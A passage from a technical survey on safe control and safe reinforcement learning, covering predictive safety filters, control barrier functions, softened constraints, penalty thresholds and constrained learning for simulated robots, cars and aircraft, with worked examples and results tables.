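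The tightening takes up more of the allowed range when correction is slow (r close to 1). With ε = 0.02 and r = 0.9, it takes up at most 20%. For the pendulum, r was about 0.995, so the limit of 185° drops to 181° one step ahead and 149° ten steps ahead, and the plan has to end within 19° of hanging down instead of within 30°. Beyond 57 steps, no state would satisfy the tightened limits, so a designer could not use a much longer horizon to make up for a small terminal set.

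Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε > 0 there is a bound on the model error with the following property. If the error stays below that bound at all times with probability p, and a first plan exists, the system respects all its limits forever with probability at least p. The error bound can be learned from data, and the filter keeps its plans out of regions where the learned bound is too large. For the pendulum, they chose the tightening by running simulations with sampled models, so the test illustrates the method but does not confirm the constants in the proof. The designer still has to supply the terminal set.

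The theorem does not guarantee that the system reaches a goal. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) simulates a car with four learned policies, each for a different parking place. A filter that followed only the most likely route reached no parking place in 50 runs in which a wall blocked that route. In the run shown in detail, the car stopped safely in front of the wall. A filter that compared its plan with all four routes at once reached a parking place in 98 of 100 runs with a 1-second horizon and 99 of 100 with a 2-second horizon, without collisions. The simulated car could stop within one time step, so it needed no terminal set.

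A designer who wants convergence has to add it separately. Standard MPC minimises a cost that penalises distance from the goal and includes a Lyapunov-like term for the last state. *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proposes handling safety, stability and performance separately by combining a learned controller with a predictive safety filter.

### What gives way first

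An unexpected gust can push the system to a state from which no plan satisfies all the limits. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) handles this case by solving two problems in order. The first finds the plan that needs the least total slack in the state limits, while the input limits stay hard because a motor cannot exceed them. The second is the usual filter problem with the state limits loosened by that slack. The filter therefore changes the proposed input as much as needed to keep the total slack at its minimum. If a plan without violations exists, the slack is zero, as it would be with an exact penalty.

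Minimising slack makes the problem solvable but does not guarantee that the system returns to safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the state limits along the plan and add a barrier condition on its last state. They prove that the total weighted slack then falls at every step if no further disturbance occurs. The total slack thus acts as a Lyapunov function, and the system returns to the states from which a plan without slack exists.

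When several limits can be relaxed, the designer may want to rank them. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (Quan, Jeddi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Not hitting the pedestrian is a hard constraint. The controller relaxes the limit on jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) first, and relaxes the limit on braking only if that is not enough. Every plan must bring the car to a stop within 5 seconds.

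The usual proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the pedestrian never comes closer than predicted. In the simulation, the predicted position shifted by 1 m after 2.5 seconds. Loosening the jerk limit alone was not enough, so the controller loosened both limits. From about 3.6 seconds, loosening only the jerk limit was enough again, and the car stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

Quan and colleagues compared this with ordinary MPC that gives each limit a slack variable with its own weight. With weights of 10 for jerk and 1,500 for braking, the controller mostly violated the jerk limit, and the result was similar. With weights of 100,000 for jerk and 10 for braking, it mostly violated the braking limit. Weights alone cannot guarantee a strict order of priority among the limits. Quadratic penalties, for example, tend to allow violations of several limits at once, because they barely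 penalize small violations.

To save time, one neural network estimates how much to loosen the limits and another predicts whether a given choice will be enough. The safety proof assumes a bound on the first network's error but does not cover wrong predictions by the second. The ranking makes sense only if the braking limit is there for comfort. If it is the brakes' physical limit, loosening it in the program does not make the car stop sooner.

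### A barrier only at the end of the plan

Some controllers impose the barrier condition at every planned step. Dokania and Nakka (2026), in *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC*, show that this makes poor use of the prediction horizon. Their simulated robot drives and turns near a round obstacle, and the barrier h is its distance from the obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop. This barrier is too cautious when the robot is driving past the obstacle or away from it, so they require h ≥ 0 only at the last planned state. At earlier steps, they require only that the robot not touch the obstacle.

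They tested 10,000 positions for each of two combinations of speed, heading and turning rate. The table shows the share of positions from which a plan exists:

| Where h ≥ 0 must hold | Horizon | 1 m/s, driving straight | 1.5 m/s, turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 2 to 21 steps | 72% | 44% |
| At the last step | 2 steps | 74% | 48% |
| At the last step | 21 steps | 84% | 80% |

If h ≥ 0 has to hold at every step, a longer prediction horizon does not help, because a next state with h ≥ 0 guarantees that the robot can stay safe. If h ≥ 0 has to hold only at the end of the horizon, the robot may pass through states with negative h as long as it can return to h ≥ 0 by then. A collision is unavoidable from some of the remaining positions, so no controller could reach 100%. The proof assumes an exact model, and without a margin for model error, the real robot may be unable to return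 to h ≥ 0.

### Computing cost and conservatism

A predictive filter chooses N inputs at every step instead of the single input chosen by the one-step program. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, the filter's problem is still a quadratic program if the model is linear and the limits and terminal set have flat sides. For nonlinear models, the problem is generally nonconvex, and a solver may fail to find a feasible plan even when one exists. The old plan, shifted by one step, then serves as both a fallback and a starting guess for the solver. With the extra computation, the designer needs only a small terminal set instead of a barrier that is valid everywhere.

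*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) reduces the computation by keeping a 4-second plan in memory and adjusting it with one quadratic program at each instant. If no better adjustment is possible, the robot continues along the stored plan and the horizon shrinks, much as in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter. The quadratic program always has a solution while part of the horizon remains, and a backup controller takes over when the horizon runs out.

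The paper compared its method, FlowBarrier, with three others in 100 simulated trips among 46 round obstacles. Two of the three paired a planner with a one-step filter, one using an ordinary barrier and the other keeping a fixed braking manoeuvre available as a backup.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBarrier | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Nonlinear MPC | 85 | 15 | 0 |
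| Planner and ordinary barrier filter | 37 | 55 | 8 |
| Planner and backup barrier filter | 44 | 55 | 0 |

The eight violations happened because the ordinary barrier program had no solution under the input limits. FlowBarrier also needed the least computing time, but the two filters ran behind a planner, so a one-step program by itself may not be slower. Safari and Hoagg assume that the robot knows its dynamics and the map exactly.

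*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) keeps the one-step program and adds a condition based on a learned estimate of how much the filter will have to intervene later. The filter can then correct an input early, even if that input is still allowed. The barrier conditions stay hard and the added condition has slack, so the new program has a solution exactly when the original does.

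## Reinforcement learning around a safety certificate

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a numerical reward, and it adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return, which is the total reward, usually with later rewards counted for less. Finding better actions requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known. Many algorithms train two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return from a given action in a given state. Training shifts the actor towards the actions with the highest estimated return.

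A robot that explores freely may eventually take an action that damages it. A designer who already has a barrier or Lyapunov function can use learning for the rest, such as estimating the model error or choosing among safe inputs. The choice of what to learn determines how much of the original guarantee still holds.

### Learning the errors in V' and h'

Choi and colleagues keep the quadratic program and use a network to correct its constraints. The network estimates the two error terms Δ1 and Δ2 for V and for each barrier, and the program adds these estimates to the nominal V' and h'. As in the Gaussian process programs, only the CLF condition has slack.

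The network's reward is minus the squared difference between the predicted and measured derivatives, with an extra penalty if the robot fails. The learner computes the measured derivatives from recorded values, as the Gaussian process methods do. Random noise added to the input provides exploration.

Ordinary regression can fit the same errors. Choi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning collects data in the states that matter as the controller improves, but they leave open which approach is better. The network also steers the robot, so in principle it can earn reward by keeping to states where the errors are easy to predict.

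The method requires that V also be a CLF for the true system, and that the model and the true system have the same relative degree, meaning that the input first appears in the same derivative of the controlled quantities in both.

They tested it on a simulation of RABBIT, a 32 kg robot that walks in a plane, with masses and inertias twice those in the model. The robot had to cross randomly spaced stepping stones and land each step within a 5 cm window. Two barriers constrained the foot's position. The second derivative of h was the lowest one the motors directly affected, so the network learned the error in that derivative. It also learned the errors in two constraints that keep the foot from slipping or lifting off.

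After 133 training episodes, which took about 75 minutes of computing, the robot crossed 20 stones without a miss or a slip. The program with the uncorrected model missed a stone after 5.6 steps on average. The trained controller also worked with an error that was absent from training, a load on the torso of a robot with the original masses, but only for loads between 43 and 72 kg. With lighter loads, its corrections for a heavy robot were probably too large.

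Training must start from a good enough model. The method still worked when the true masses were 0.7 times the model's, but it failed at 0.5 times. In that case, the uncorrected program failed after 0.06 seconds, which made training much harder.

The safety constraint stays hard in this program, but unlike the constraints in the Gaussian process programs, it has no margin for the network's remaining error. At best, an enlarged safe set stays invariant, and we don't know how much larger it is because the error has no known bound. Choi and colleagues also note that the program may have no solution once it includes the friction constraints, although learning made this much rarer.

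### What a filtered learner observes

A safety filter can instead override the unsafe actions of a policy that learns freely. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a leader at 10 m/s, the barrier condition requires braking at 3.33 m/s² or harder. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 3.33 m/s² and the car stays safe. The learning algorithm then has to attribute this result to either the proposed acceleration or the applied braking.

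*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) trains the critic on the input that the filter applied. The critic then learns the effect of braking but gets no data on accelerating at this gap, so its estimate for accelerating is unreliable. The actor is still updated using the critic's estimates for its own proposals, including those the filter would replace, so it can drift towards an input that the critic overrates.

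*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) records the proposal instead, which makes the filter part of the system that the policy controls. Kushwaha and Biron object that the proposal did not produce the recorded next state. But the critic can still learn consistent values for proposals as long as the filter stays the same, because a given proposal in a given state then always leads to the same applied input. Eisele and colleagues start a new record whenever they train a new filter.

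Recording proposals has a different drawback. At this gap, every proposal above −3.33 m/s² leads to the same braking and earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to brake by itself. Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum policy, which broke its limits when it ran without the filter, may have learned to depend on the filter in this way. This dependence is harmless while the filter works, but it matters when the filter has no solution or uses a wrong model.

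A common remedy is to penalize the policy when its actions need correction. Eisele and colleagues subtract the distance between the proposed and applied inputs from the reward. For the car, that distance would be 4.33. Kushwaha and Biron add a penalty to the actor's objective that grows with the square of the amount by which the proposed input violates the barrier condition. In one of their tasks, where a cart balances a pole while following a moving target, the trained policy needed correction in only about 0.02% of steps.

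Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, train a second network to imitate past corrections, add its output to the policy's proposed action, and pass the sum to the filter. The filter then has less to correct, but the policy itself may remain unsafe without the second network.

Too much correction can also stop a policy from learning. When Kushwaha and Biron tightened the barrier condition on a simulated two-legged robot called Walker, the filter overrode the policy in 85% of steps, and the return fell from 2,607 to about 26. The robot broke its speed limit in only 6.7% of steps, but this was mainly because it had not learned to walk properly.

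### Filters with slack on the safety condition

Kushwaha and Biron learn the filter's model from data as well. They extend the state with 32 bell-shaped functions of it, collect everything in a vector z, and fit a linear model z_(t+1) = Az_t + Bu_t to 10,000 transitions from random actions. (The Koopman operator in the title is the theory behind such linear descriptions of nonlinear systems.) With a barrier that is linear in z, the safety condition is linear in the input:

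h(Az_t + Bu_t) ≥ (1 − η)h(z_t) + ρ − ξ.

Here η limits how much h may fall in one step. The margin ρ is the 95th percentile of the errors in the predicted h over 2,000 held-out transitions. The slack ξ ≥ 0 carries a heavy penalty, but it relaxes the safety condition itself, so the constraint is no longer hard. The safe set stays invariant only if the slack is zero at every step and the prediction error never exceeds ρ.

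The second condition is hard to ensure. A margin set at the 95th percentile of the held-out errors fails about once in 20 steps, even on data like the held-out set. To hold for both barriers over 1,000 steps with 98% probability, the margin could fail at most once in 100,000 steps, and 2,000 recorded errors are too few to establish that. The errors also come from random actions, while the trained policy visits other states. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues had the same problem with their held-out margins.

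Kushwaha and Biron compared the filter with the same learning algorithm without a filter, with a fixed penalty on violations, and with a penalty that adapts during training. The table gives the share of time steps outside the safe set, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Koopman filter | No safety measure | Fixed penalty | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 0% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 20.4% |
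| Cart and pole, tracking | 0% | 35.0% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.4% | 12.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Walker, speed limit | 37.0% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 3.3% |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 82.8% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.7% |

The zeros for the cart need some caution. The cart had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so the smaller of its two barriers, 0.2 − x and x + 0.2, cannot exceed 0.2. Yet the paper reports a minimum barrier value of 1.94 for the balancing task. The filtered and unfiltered policies also had the same average cost per episode on that task, 9.6, although the unfiltered one supposedly spent 23% of its time outside the limit. The test may have used different units or a wider limit than the one stated.

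The quadrotor's thrust hardly affects its altitude one step later, so the filter could barely influence a barrier based on altitude alone. Kushwaha and Biron therefore used a weighted sum of the height above the limit and the vertical speed as the barrier, which made the input's effect on it 40 times as large. Keeping this sum nonnegative is the same as imposing an ordinary CBF condition on the altitude.

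A large ρ explains much of the failure on the two running robots. It was about 0.001 for the cart and the quadrotor but 0.70 for Walker and 1.78 for HalfCheetah, because the linear model cannot predict the abrupt change in speed at each contact with the ground. With η = 0.9, Walker must stay at least 0.78 below the limit to hold a constant speed without slack. HalfCheetah's return also dropped by 70%, which Kushwaha and Biron attribute to the penalty on the actor.

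They also say that any input satisfies the condition once the robot is far outside the safe set, which switches the filter off. Their formula does not support this, because at h = −10 it requires h to reach −0.3 in a single step. The program more likely used slack.

CAPSULE also puts slack on the barrier condition. Its model is an ensemble of networks, each of the form f(x) + g(x)u. Narava and colleagues train the ensemble on a million recorded transitions before the policy starts to learn. If the slack never exceeds ε and the model is accurate enough, the system stays in the larger set h ≥ −ε/α. But the program computes the slack as it runs, so the designer does not know this set in advance.

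The margin for model error is also doubtful. It uses the average noise level that the networks predict and ignores how much they disagree, although disagreement is the usual sign that an ensemble lacks data. As printed, the formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state, which for a speed limit lowers the predicted speed and loosens the condition.

Narava and colleagues trained CAPSULE on the Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper robots, all with speed limits. They compared it with TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, which limit the expected cost, and set that limit to zero. Over five training runs, CAPSULE had the fewest violations on each robot, with returns close to the baselines' (the paper plots the violation counts without listing them). On HalfCheetah, every method, including CAPSULE, still broke the speed limit often. The filter therefore helps on average but does not enforce a hard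 constraint, which would allow no violations.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* identifies infeasibility and deadlock as the open problems of hard safety filters. Adding slack to the safety constraint removes infeasibility but makes the constraint soft.

### Choosing among safe controllers

A filter is unnecessary if every action available to the learner is safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. At each step, the learner picks one of a finite number of feedback gains instead of commanding thrust or torque. Each gain stabilizes the quadcopter and keeps its tracking error within a bounded set.

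The trained policy was tested in 40 flights, as were two versions that sometimes choose at random and one that always does. None of the 160 flights became unsafe, and the largest pitch angle was 19°. Learning improved only performance. The trained policy had an average return of −1,873 with 27 gain changes per flight, compared with −2,353 and 987 for the policy that always chooses at random.

The constraint has no slack, but the proof is incomplete because it finds a Lyapunov function and an invariant set for only one fixed gain. Another gain may have a different invariant set, and switching between stable controllers can make a system unstable. Consider a unit mass on a spring with very little damping, where the controller can set the stiffness to 1 or 9. Either setting alone brings the mass to rest. But if the controller uses 9 whenever the mass moves towards the centre and 1 whenever it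 moves away, a mass released at distance 1 reaches the centre at a speed of about 3 and swings out to nearly 3 on the other side, and each later swing is almost three times as large as the one before.

A learner could find such a pattern, particularly early in training. A single Lyapunov function that decreases under every gain would rule this out, and so would a long enough minimum time between switches. Tsai and colleagues mention a minimum time but do not prove that it is long enough. The random policy switched 987 times in 1,000 steps, so any minimum time imposed on it cannot have been longer than one step. The proof also assumes an exact model and motors without limits.

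### A safe region that grows with data

The quadratic program treats stability as a soft constraint, whereas *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) makes it a hard one. A state counts as safe if the current policy brings the system from there to the goal, so safety means staying in the region of attraction. If there are also forbidden states, the designer can choose a sublevel set of V that avoids them.

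The method needs a Lyapunov function V, an initial policy that stabilizes the system near the goal, and bounds on how fast the dynamics and the policy can vary. A Gaussian process learns the model error and gives an upper bound on V at the next state. The learner then repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy on the current model.
2. Find the largest sublevel set of V in which V is certain to decrease under the new policy.
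3. Among the states in this set and the inputs that certainly keep the next state in it, try the pair about which the model is least certain.
4. Add the measurement to the model.

The exploratory input only has to keep the system in the set, from which the current policy can bring it back, even if the input does not lower V.

Step 2 checks a grid of states because it cannot check infinitely many. If every state is within τ of a grid point, V has to decrease at each grid point by more than Lτ, where L depends on bounds on how fast V, the dynamics and the policy vary. For example, take x_(t+1) = 1.2x_t + u_t with u = −0.7x and V = |x|, for which L is 3.04. With τ = 0.01 and a model error of up to 0.05, the test succeeds only where |x| > 0.16. Closer to the goal, V decreases too little to pass the test, and the guarantee has to rely on the initial policy.

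Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the verified set always lies inside the true region of attraction and no exploratory input takes the system out of that region. After finitely many measurements, their method also explores at least as much as a method that knows the next value of V to a chosen accuracy inside the safe set. Like proofs for other Gaussian process methods, theirs requires a known bound on the smoothness of the model error.

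They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, using a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the verified region was much larger than the initial one and still lay inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell. This version fixes the confidence factor at 2, so the stated probability applies to each state separately instead of to all states at once. It also lacks the guarantee on exploration.

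The grid limits the method to small systems. With 1,000 points per axis, the pendulum's two state variables need a million points, while Walker's 17 would need 10^51.

Eisele and colleagues' Dyna-SAuR also expands a trusted region with data, but it trains a network instead of checking a grid as Berkenkamp and colleagues do. The designer supplies initial data and a definition of failure, but doesn't have to supply V or h. An ensemble of networks learns the dynamics, and agreement among them indicates where the model is reliable. Another network learns the filter inside this learned model. At each state it outputs a direction w and a number b, and the filter allows only inputs u with w·u ≥ b. An ordinary CBF condition has the same form, with w = L_gh and b = −αh − L_fh.

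The filter network receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the system stays both safe and in the reliable region. If the system becomes unsafe or leaves the region, the network receives a penalty of 100 and the run ends. A small penalty for excluding many inputs keeps the filter from becoming too strict. The policy then learns with this filter in place, and its new data improve the model. Training then starts again with a larger reliable region.

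The safety constraint has no slack, but the filter always has a solution because w and b always leave some inputs within the limits. Whether that solution is safe depends on the training. In theory, the filter's expected return gives a lower bound on the average time to failure. An expected return of 0 implies at least 69 steps, and one of 99, close to the maximum of 100, implies at least 527. But a network estimates this return in a learned model, so there is no formal guarantee for the real system.

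Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag in the CAPSULE tests), DH-RL (an earlier learned filter), and Infoprop-Dyna (a model-based learner without a safety mechanism). In ten training runs on a task where a cart had to carry a balanced pole close to the end of its track, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. On both this task and Walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the others. Dyna-SAuR had the highest return of the three methods with safety mechanisms on the cart task, and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

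These counts exclude the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints: 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for Walker. The baselines had the same number of steps before the count began. On a real robot, this data would have to come from a separate safe controller or existing logs. On Walker, the return stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues name slow growth of the reliable region in high dimensions as a limitation.

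## Reinforcement learning without a given certificate

Most of the learners in the previous section started with a barrier, a Lyapunov function or a set of stabilizing gains. Here the designer has neither a certificate nor a model and can only recognize a failure when it happens. The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system fails.

### How large a penalty is enough

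Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a short path through a forbidden state or by a detour with 10 less total reward. With a penalty M of 9 for entering the forbidden state, the best policy takes the short path every time. At M = 10 the two paths are equally good, and above 10 the best policy takes the detour. Raising M further changes nothing, because the detour never incurs the penalty. The linear penalty on slack has the same kind of threshold.

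With discounting, the threshold also depends on when the failure happens. If the forbidden state is 100 steps away and γ = 0.99, the penalty M is discounted to 37% of its size, so M must exceed about 27 to outweigh a discounted saving of 10.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite threshold exists for a broad class of problems. The result uses the viability kernel, the largest safe set, outside which failure is eventually unavoidable.

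A value function gives the highest return attainable from each state. Massiani and colleagues call it safe if every policy that attains it keeps the system in the kernel, from any start in the kernel, and earns as much as the best safe policy. In discrete time, every penalty above

M* = [r_out(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − G] / γ^T

makes the value function safe. Here T is the longest possible time to failure from a state outside the kernel, and r_out is the highest reward per step there. The highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel is r_leave, and the lowest for a step that ends inside it is r_stay. G is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel.

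The bracket compares the most the system could earn on its way to failure with the least it could earn by staying safe. Dividing by γ^T compensates for the delay before the penalty arrives. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, a penalty of 11.1 is enough when failure is immediate. The bound rises to 32 for a delay of 10 steps and to about 2,160 for 50 steps. Penalizing the system as soon as it leaves the kernel therefore helps, if the designer can detect this.

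The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite with a weak thruster that had to stay within a range of distances from a planet. When the reward was 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. A reward for being near the target distance at any speed raised the required penalty to 111, since the satellite could collect it while drifting towards a failure. When high speeds and thrust instead lowered the reward, the required penalty was 136.

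The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a single T that covers every state outside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues note that the last assumption rules out Lipschitz dynamics in continuous time, which are standard in most of control theory.

The earlier system x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 shows what can go wrong. If failure means |x| ≥ 2, the kernel is |x| ≤ 1. Let the reward be x per second, discounted by e^(−2t), until the system fails. At x = 1 the best safe policy holds the state there and earns 0.5. Now suppose the system moves on to 1 + ε and then applies u = −1. The state drifts away as 1 + εe^t and fails after ln(1/ε) seconds, by which time the discount has shrunk the penalty to ε²M. From 1 + ε, this policy earns

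0.5 + ε − (1.5 + M)ε²,

which is more than 0.5 for small enough ε, however large M is. With M = 100 and ε = 0.005, the system fails after 5.3 seconds and still earns more than the best safe policy. No finite penalty is enough here. A longer time horizon helps: with a discount of e^(−t/2), the penalty shrinks only to √ε·M, and the same drift no longer pays.

### Why the penalty does not protect the training

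The theorem describes the best policy, which the learner does not have yet. A learner that knows nothing about the forbidden state will rate the short path better by 10 until it has crossed that state at least once. Raising M from 11 to 1,000 does not make the first crossing less likely. If the learner takes random actions to explore, it can keep crossing the forbidden state even after it has learned about the penalty.

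A very large penalty can even make learning harder. In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, So and Fan (2023) trained a simulated one-legged hopper to stop in a target zone without tilting or crouching too far. They penalized each step in proportion to the size of the violation. The trained policy was safe in 0% of runs with a penalty weight of 0, 68% with a weight of 1 and 4% with a weight of 10. They suspect that the large costs destabilized training at the highest weight. Massiani and colleagues point out that their proof does not hold for neural networks, because a network's estimates inside and outside the kernel influence each other.

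### Policies that stay random

Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, to the reward. The optimal policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the return that follows from the action, including later entropy. If the robot with the detour makes only one choice, it takes the short path with probability 1/(1 + e^((M − 10)/α)):

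| Penalty M | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 12% |

No finite penalty brings this probability to zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large enough penalty brings the probability of every unsafe action in the kernel below any level the designer chooses, and that above a finite threshold, the policy's mode, which always takes the most likely action, is safe. The designer can therefore train the random policy and deploy its mode. The proofs assume deterministic dynamics and finitely many states and actions.

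Rewarding entropy also has the useful side effect of making the best policy keep some distance from hazards. In the middle of a grid, a robot may have four safe moves, which allow an entropy of up to ln 4 = 1.39. Next to a cliff it has three, so a safe policy can reach only ln 3 = 1.10. The maximum entropy bonus is therefore 0.29α lower for each step along the edge.

To test this, they trained policies to lean a simulated pendulum with limited torque towards an angle that it could not hold, with a penalty for tilting past 90°. Policies trained with a larger α leaned less far. They also avoided failure at higher levels of random torque noise, which was added after training. On a hopping robot, a larger α gave a slower gait, and some policies stood still. A larger α can also outweigh a fixed penalty, so the penalty has to increase with α.

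The tests counted failures over 100 episodes after training, and the theorems also apply only to the finished policy. During training, the learner still had to find out where the penalties were.

### Budgets and multipliers

A Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds the average-cost constraint described earlier, so the task is to maximize the expected return while keeping the expected total cost within a budget d.

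Multiplier methods maximize the return minus a penalty, λ(cost − d). They raise λ while the cost exceeds the budget d and lower it otherwise. Suppose the robot's budget allows 0.05 crossings of the forbidden state per run. The best policy within that budget takes the short path in 5% of runs, which saves 0.5 on average. But the policy that maximizes the penalized return always crosses if λ is below 10 and never crosses if λ is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two is equally good, including always crossing.

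*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, uses a two-state example to show that the correct multiplier allows a policy that meets the budget but doesn't exclude policies that break it.

A budget of zero removes this difficulty in principle. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Ganai, Gong and colleagues object in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers usually choose a positive budget. A zero budget also causes a numerical problem, according to So and Fan, because the multiplier λ can then only rise. If some runs start outside the viability kernel, no policy can bring the cost to zero, and λ keeps growing until it hits a limit or training becomes unstable.

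### Minimizing a bound on the cost

So and Fan's alternative is to put the bound on the cost of the task and leave safety without a price. Let l(x) ≥ 0 be the cost of being away from the goal. The original problem is to minimize the sum of l(x_k) over all steps subject to h(x_k) ≥ 0 at every step. They introduce a number z, which is a budget for this sum, and split the problem in two. The inner problem is

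Φ(x_0, z) = min over policies of max{ max_k(−h(x_k)), Σ l(x_k) − z },

and the outer problem is

minimize z subject to Φ(x_0, z) ≤ 0.

The inner problem has no constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it with some changes. Φ is zero or less only if a single policy both stays safe at every step and keeps the cost within z. The smallest z for which Φ is zero or less is the lowest cost of reaching the goal safely. This reformulation is called the epigraph form.

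Suppose the robot's short path costs 20 and has h = −1 at its worst point, while the detour costs 30 and keeps h at 2 or above. For z = 25, the short path gives max{1, −5} = 1 and the detour gives max{−2, 5} = 5. The inner problem selects the short path, but Φ = 1 is positive, so this z is not allowed. At z = 30, the detour gives max{−2, 0} = 0, so 30 is the smallest allowed z. Finding it doesn't require the designer to know how many units of cost a violation is worth.

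If z is too large, the policy becomes too cautious. With z = 40, a path that has a cost of 36 and keeps h at 3 or more ranks above the detour, although the extra clearance serves no purpose.

The remaining budget shrinks as the system moves, so z_(k+1) = z_k − l(x_k), and

Φ(x_k, z_k) = min over u_k of max{ −h(x_k), Φ(x_(k+1), z_(k+1)) }.

So and Fan train a policy that takes both x and z as inputs, using random values of z. They then use bisection to find the smallest allowed z for many states, and train another network to predict it. Because z is only subtracted, it doesn't change the scale of the training gradients the way a multiplier does.

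Their hardest test was a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables and four inputs. The jet had to settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high. The table shows the shares of runs that stayed safe and that settled at the target altitude:

| Method | Safe | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
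| Penalty weight 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| Multiplier, zero budget | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Epigraph form, z = 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Epigraph form, z = 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Epigraph form, learned z | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The multiplier method and the epigraph form were about equally safe, but only the epigraph form also brought the jet to its target. Some of the 17.7% of runs that were unsafe may have started outside the viability kernel, where no controller could have kept them safe. Setting z = 0 throughout did almost as well as using the learned z, so most of the gain on this task came from the inner problem. The outer problem added about three percentage points to the safety rate.

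The two formulations are exactly equivalent, but So and Fan do not prove that the trained networks solve either. Their method needs a simulator and does not account for differences between the simulator and the real jet. It does not limit the number of crashes during training, which is acceptable only because they happen in the simulator.

### Safety first, reward second

Outside the viability kernel, no policy can satisfy a zero-violation constraint, but the controller must still act, so Ganai and colleagues give it a different task there. They estimate q(x), the probability that even the safest policy starting from x will eventually violate the constraint. For any policy, the probability of a violation is 1 in an unsafe state and elsewhere equals its average over the possible next states, so a network can learn it step by step.

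In a deterministic system, q is either 0 or 1. Where q = 0, the policy maximizes the return subject to zero violations. Where q = 1, it minimizes the discounted sum of violations regardless of the return. An earlier method minimized the largest violation instead, which can leave the system unsafe indefinitely. Suppose two routes both begin with a violation of 1, but one is safe again after two steps and the other continues with violations of 0.9 forever. Their largest violations are equal, but the first route has the smaller sum. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system, their optimal policy returns to safety whenever some policy can, if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

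In a random environment the order of priority is less strict. The objective becomes

(1 − q)·(return) − q·(discounted violations).

If the safest policy fails with probability 5%, the return has a weight of 0.95 and the violations only 0.05. The priority of safety then depends on the constraint of zero violations, which itself applies only with probability 1 − q.

They report high returns with few or no violations on simulated robots, and prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy, though convergence does not rule out violations during training. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, later tested the method on simulated drones that had to fly to a target. The drones were safe but barely moved and earned almost no reward.

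### Learning the certificate along with the policy

A learner can also build its own Lyapunov function. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, do this, although their designer still has to supply the barriers and a nominal model. Their Lyapunov function L(x) is the expected discounted sum of future distances from the goal, which a network learns in the same way as a critic learns the return. The actor then has to satisfy

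h(x_(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_t) and L(x_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − β)L(x_t),

where η and β are rates between 0 and 1.

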